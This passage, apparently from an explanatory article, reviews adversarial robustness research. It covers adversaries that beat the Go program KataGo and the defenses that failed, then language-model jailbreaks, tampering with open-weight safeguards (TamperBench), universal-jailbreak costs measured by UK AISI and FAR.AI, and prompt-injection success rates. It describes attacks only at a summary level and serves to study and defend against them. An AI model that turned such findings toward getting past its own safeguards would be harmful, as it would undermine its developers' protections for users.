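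The remaining possibility is that deep learning in general produces rules that work on common cases and fail on rare ones. The transformer result fits this, but the explanation is hard to test separately in Go because all the programs discussed here use neural networks. Researchers have compared transformers with convolutional networks more often in image recognition, where some studies find transformers modestly more robust and others dispute it.

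### Changing how the program learns

If self-play causes the weakness, a program should train against more varied opponents. Tseng and colleagues propose policy-space response oracles (PSRO), among other methods. PSRO maintains a population of strategies. Each round works out how best to mix the existing strategies, trains a new one to beat that mixture, and adds it to the population. Their own iterated defense was narrower, since every adversary descended from the previous one and all of them used a ring. A population might include more kinds of attack, but training all its members would require a lot of compute, and finding attacks was already the most compute-intensive part.

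They also suggest the approach behind DeepNash, a program for Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces. DeepNash is designed to reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an opponent cannot exploit an exact equilibrium strategy. The method has worked in Stratego, whose tree of possible plays is 10^175 times larger than Go's. But DeepNash only approximates an equilibrium, and an approximation can still contain rare, serious errors. The researchers tested neither method on KataGo.

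They also suggest letting the program keep learning while people try to attack it. Victim-play depends on a frozen opponent that the adversary can play for months, and a program that changed in response to attacks would no longer be frozen.

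## What the Go results imply for other capable AI systems

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because they expected it to be unusually easy to make an AI system robust at the game. Three natural defenses failed, so they conclude that developers working on more open-ended tasks should expect robustness to be even harder to achieve. That conclusion depends on Go being an easy case.

### Why Go should be an easy case

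Tseng and colleagues first argue that because KataGo is superhuman, attacks that beat it can't be working only because the system is weak. Adam Gleave, a co-author of both Go papers, couldn't rule out that explanation in 2020, when he studied adversaries that beat simulated humanoids in two-player contests. The humanoids performed below human level, so nobody could tell whether more skill would have protected them.

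The rules also limit the attacker. On each turn, an adversary can play on one of at most 361 points or pass, whereas a chatbot's user can type anything. A Go program should also get plenty of practice against hostile play, because every opponent in training is trying to win.

Making a Go AI more robust need not weaken its ordinary play. In image recognition, training a classifier to withstand small malicious changes can make it less accurate on normal pictures. Go has no such conflict in principle, because one side's gain is the other's loss, and an opponent could not exploit a perfect player. The defenders also had a clear first target, because people understand the cyclic attack well enough to teach novices how to stop it. Nobody had designed the 2022 network to be robust, so there was obvious room for improvement.

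Tseng and colleagues conclude that developers cannot count on superhuman average performance and simple defenses to make a system robust, since KataGo had both and was still vulnerable. They also conclude that more open-ended applications will probably be harder to make robust, but this is less certain because Go isn't easier in every respect. An adversary has few choices per move but hundreds of moves in which to arrange a trap. The iterated defense also made KataGo somewhat weaker. A Go program has to respond to every position, while a language model can refuse a request and its provider can block the answer with a separate filter.

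In 2024, Tseng and colleagues wrote that the average performance of language models struggled to surpass that of humans. By late 2025, however, models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended biology questions and at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. This makes Go less of a special case and the Go results more relevant, because language models now also far exceed most people at some tasks and could have similar gaps in robustness.

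### Objections to generalizing from Go

Go programs like KataGo learn from games against themselves, whereas language models learn first from text written by a vast number of people. If self-play produced the blind spot, a model with more varied training might not have one.

However, image classifiers and language models also fail badly under attack, and so did the Go network trained only on human games. The objection is stronger against proposed remedies, because training against a more varied population of opponents might fix a Go program but do little for a chatbot.

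The defenses also helped. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the research for general readers, notes that the new attacks took more training compute than the attack on the undefended KataGo. In practice, a defense may be good enough if attacking it takes more compute than most attackers have.

Once someone discovers an attack, other people can reuse it. Pelrine, for example, needed just three attempts to copy the big adversary's strategy. The difficulty of discovering an attack therefore protects a system only until someone finds one and shares it, unless the developer can quickly block it.

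The most serious objection concerns the attacker's access. The Go adversaries could query a frozen network without limit for months, but a company that hosts a model can see the queries, restrict suspicious accounts and update the model. Tseng and colleagues suggest **stateful defenses**, which keep a memory across interactions. In 2020, Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed one that uses past queries to detect someone searching for an attack.

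A company can respond to a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards, after releasing the model, as Anthropic did in 2026. It released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. On June 12, the US government restricted access because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. It restored access on July 1, and AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* describes the jailbreak as addressed. The Go victims in the experiments had no such response available during an attack. But Anthropic's response came after someone had found the jailbreak, and it took the model offline for more than two weeks.

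Attackers can also evade monitoring by developing an attack on an open program and then using it on a closed one, as human players did with the cyclic attack, so the closed program receives few suspicious queries. Updates don't guarantee safety either, since the continuous adversary kept adapting to KataGo's new networks. None of these measures works for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control.

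### Whether an exploitable program is superhuman

A 2023 online post argued that there were probably no superhuman Go programs, because strong human players could beat the best ones. The post originally described Go as "unsolved". One commenter objected that nobody had ever solved Go, since solving a game means working out its result under perfect play, a much higher standard than beating every human.

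The same commenter questioned whether the human players deserved the credit, because a computer had used a substantial amount of compute to find their strategy. The commenter imagined someone training a program to beat a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen by querying it millions of times, and asked whether playing the program's moves would count as beating Carlsen. Another commenter saw nothing odd in this, since anyone preparing to play Carlsen would study his games with a computer and use whatever it found. A further reply was that Carlsen would probably have an answer ready if he kept playing the same opening.

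A human champion who loses to a trick can prepare for the next game, while a program that isn't retrained will keep losing to it. The objection about who deserves credit for the attack matters less for safety, because the system fails whether a person or a computer devised it.

The journal Nature asked the researchers about the word "superhuman" in July 2024, in a report that Scientific American reprinted as *Can AI Be Superhuman?*. Gleave had wrestled with the word and said the team now used "typically superhuman". David Wu called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". These answers largely settle the dispute over the word, because the two sides were measuring different things. Average strength matters to a player who uses KataGo to review games, but anyone relying on a system that someone else is trying to make fail needs to know how it performs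 in the worst case, which is what the paper's definition of human robustness tests.

Stephen Casper, an outside researcher at MIT, told Nature that the results were "some of the strongest evidence to date" that it is hard to make advanced models behave robustly. Another outside researcher, Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, said they left significant uncertainty about how to build real-world agents that people can trust. But Zhang was wary of concluding that humans will keep important cognitive advantages for some time, and saw the main lesson as being that "we do not fully understand the AI systems we build today".

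Gleave said that if researchers cannot solve the problem in a domain as simple as Go, there seems little prospect in the near term of patching similar problems, such as jailbreaks in ChatGPT. Several studies since then, some of which Tseng co-authored, have measured how robust language models are to adversarial attacks.

### Does a larger language model resist attacks better?

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Tseng joined the project in August 2024, after the paper's first version, and ran many of the evaluations for the version published in 2025.

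Most of the tests were classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam, because wrong labels are easy to count. The researchers attacked only examples that a model had already labeled correctly, so a mistake after the attack reflected a lack of robustness rather than a lack of ability.

Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. When the task was to judge whether a movie review was positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On the spam task, however, one model was less robust than another that had less than a fiftieth as many parameters.

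Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. On several tasks, it cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute. They also kept most of their robustness when the researchers changed the attack slightly, but no model reliably withstood a bigger change. The Go defenses were limited in the same way, working against known attacks but failing against new ones.

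Howe and colleagues also measured how much compute an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender uses more for adversarial training. On logarithmic scales, the relationship is roughly a straight line, with a slope *s* below 1 at every model size studied. Doubling the defender's compute therefore multiplies the attacker's requirement by 2^*s*, which is less than 2. With a slope of 0.5, for example, the attacker would need only about 1.4 times as much. If both sides double their compute, the attacker has more than it needs to maintain its 2% success rate.

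However, as models grew, the compute needed to attack them rose relative to the compute needed to defend them. If this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large, adversarially trained model will eventually take more compute than defending it. This is the most hopeful result for defenders in Tseng's published work, but the prediction extrapolates beyond the model sizes tested, and the evidence comes mainly from classifiers. The Go experiments cannot confirm it because they did not vary the size of a defended network in a controlled way.

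### Does more reasoning help?

Many language models can reason at length before they answer, much as KataGo can search longer before it moves. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether longer reasoning made OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. The success rate of many attacks fell toward zero as the models reasoned longer, even though the researchers had not trained them to resist those attacks. In some important cases, more reasoning did not help.

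*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) extended the finding to open models but found that the benefit reverses if an attacker can see the model's intermediate reasoning. So whether extra reasoning protects a model depends partly on how its developer deploys it.

How much extra computation at answer time helps may also depend on how robust the model already is. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) compared models that process images and text after different amounts of adversarial training, and found that the extra computation helped the more robust models most. The proposed explanation is that a model can use extra reasoning better when the parts of an attack resemble its training data.

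The results in Go fit this pattern only partly. Against the original adversary, the undefended 2022 network gained roughly 40 Elo points per doubling of search, judging by the win rates at 4,096 and ten million visits. Between 4,096 and 65,536 visits, the December 2023 network gained about 70 points per doubling against the continuous adversary. But the May 2024 network and v9 gained only about 37 and 30, respectively, against their strongest adversaries. The comparison is rough because the opponents and search ranges differ. Still, adversarial training did not consistently make extra search more valuable against the strongest attacks.

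### Defenses for models that anyone can modify

An attacker with an open-weight model can change the model itself, which is far more access than the Go adversaries had. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measures how well safeguards survive such tampering. Tseng is its second author, and Pelrine and Casper are also co-authors.

The researchers tested 21 models, including five with added defenses, against nine kinds of tampering. An automated grader scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more harmful answers. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by no more than 10%. Without that limit, an attack could count as successful even if it left the model too damaged to be useful.

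All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the worst attack. One defense, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model's knowledge score was only about 0.18 before any tampering, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. That is a much larger loss of capability than v9 had in Go.

In another experiment, Hossain and colleagues tuned two defenses against a weakened attack. In the best case, this cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every tuned version scored at least 0.82. As in Go, success against a limited attack did not reliably predict what a determined attacker could do.

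These results are bad news for open-weight models, but they are less informative about hosted models, whose users cannot change the weights. Most of the tested models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. In a preliminary test, two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, were about as easy to tamper with.

### What it costs to defeat the safeguards

UK AISI also has expert attackers test the safeguards of hosted models. By late 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. In that sense, Gleave's forecast had held. But for requests related to biological misuse, its experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later.

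This roughly 40-fold increase comes from comparing only two models, in one of the most heavily defended areas. The first model was also broken with an attack that was already public, while breaking the second required a new one. UK AISI found much less progress in other areas and for some other developers.

AISI also found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. In data from a public competition, differences in ability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort developers put into them. This agrees with the central lesson from Go, that skill alone does not make a system robust, but it also suggests that work on defenses helps. A 2025 study that Tseng co-authored, listed on *Tom Tseng*, found that several filters together can stop ordinary attacks but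 still fail against an attack designed for that combination.

FAR.AI, Tseng's employer, has since estimated the cost of attacking four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports an automated test that searched for universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. The testers found one for Grok 4.5 at an estimated cost of $58 and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one with their tools would cost more than $14,000.

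The dollar figures resemble the training-compute measure of robustness in Go. A low figure from a successful attack shows that a model can be broken for that price or less, but a high figure from a failed search shows only that one set of tools did not work. FAR.AI held back some attacks and assumed a low-effort attacker, and it warns that a skilled person could probably find far more weaknesses. Its failure to break two models is therefore consistent with AISI's earlier success against every system, since AISI used experts who could spend hours on a single target.

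Models have also become better at resisting prompt injection, in which an attack reaches a model through outside material it reads. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that, on one benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The rate was 16.5% for the best model from another company and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, barely below the 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

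Bruce Schneier, the security expert who writes the blog, thinks complete prevention is impossible but that blocking can work much better in specific cases. A reader disputed that complete prevention is impossible, arguing that a different model design might separate trusted from untrusted text. The benchmark cannot settle this, and 15 attempts is very few compared with the thousands of GPU-days used to produce the strongest Go adversaries.
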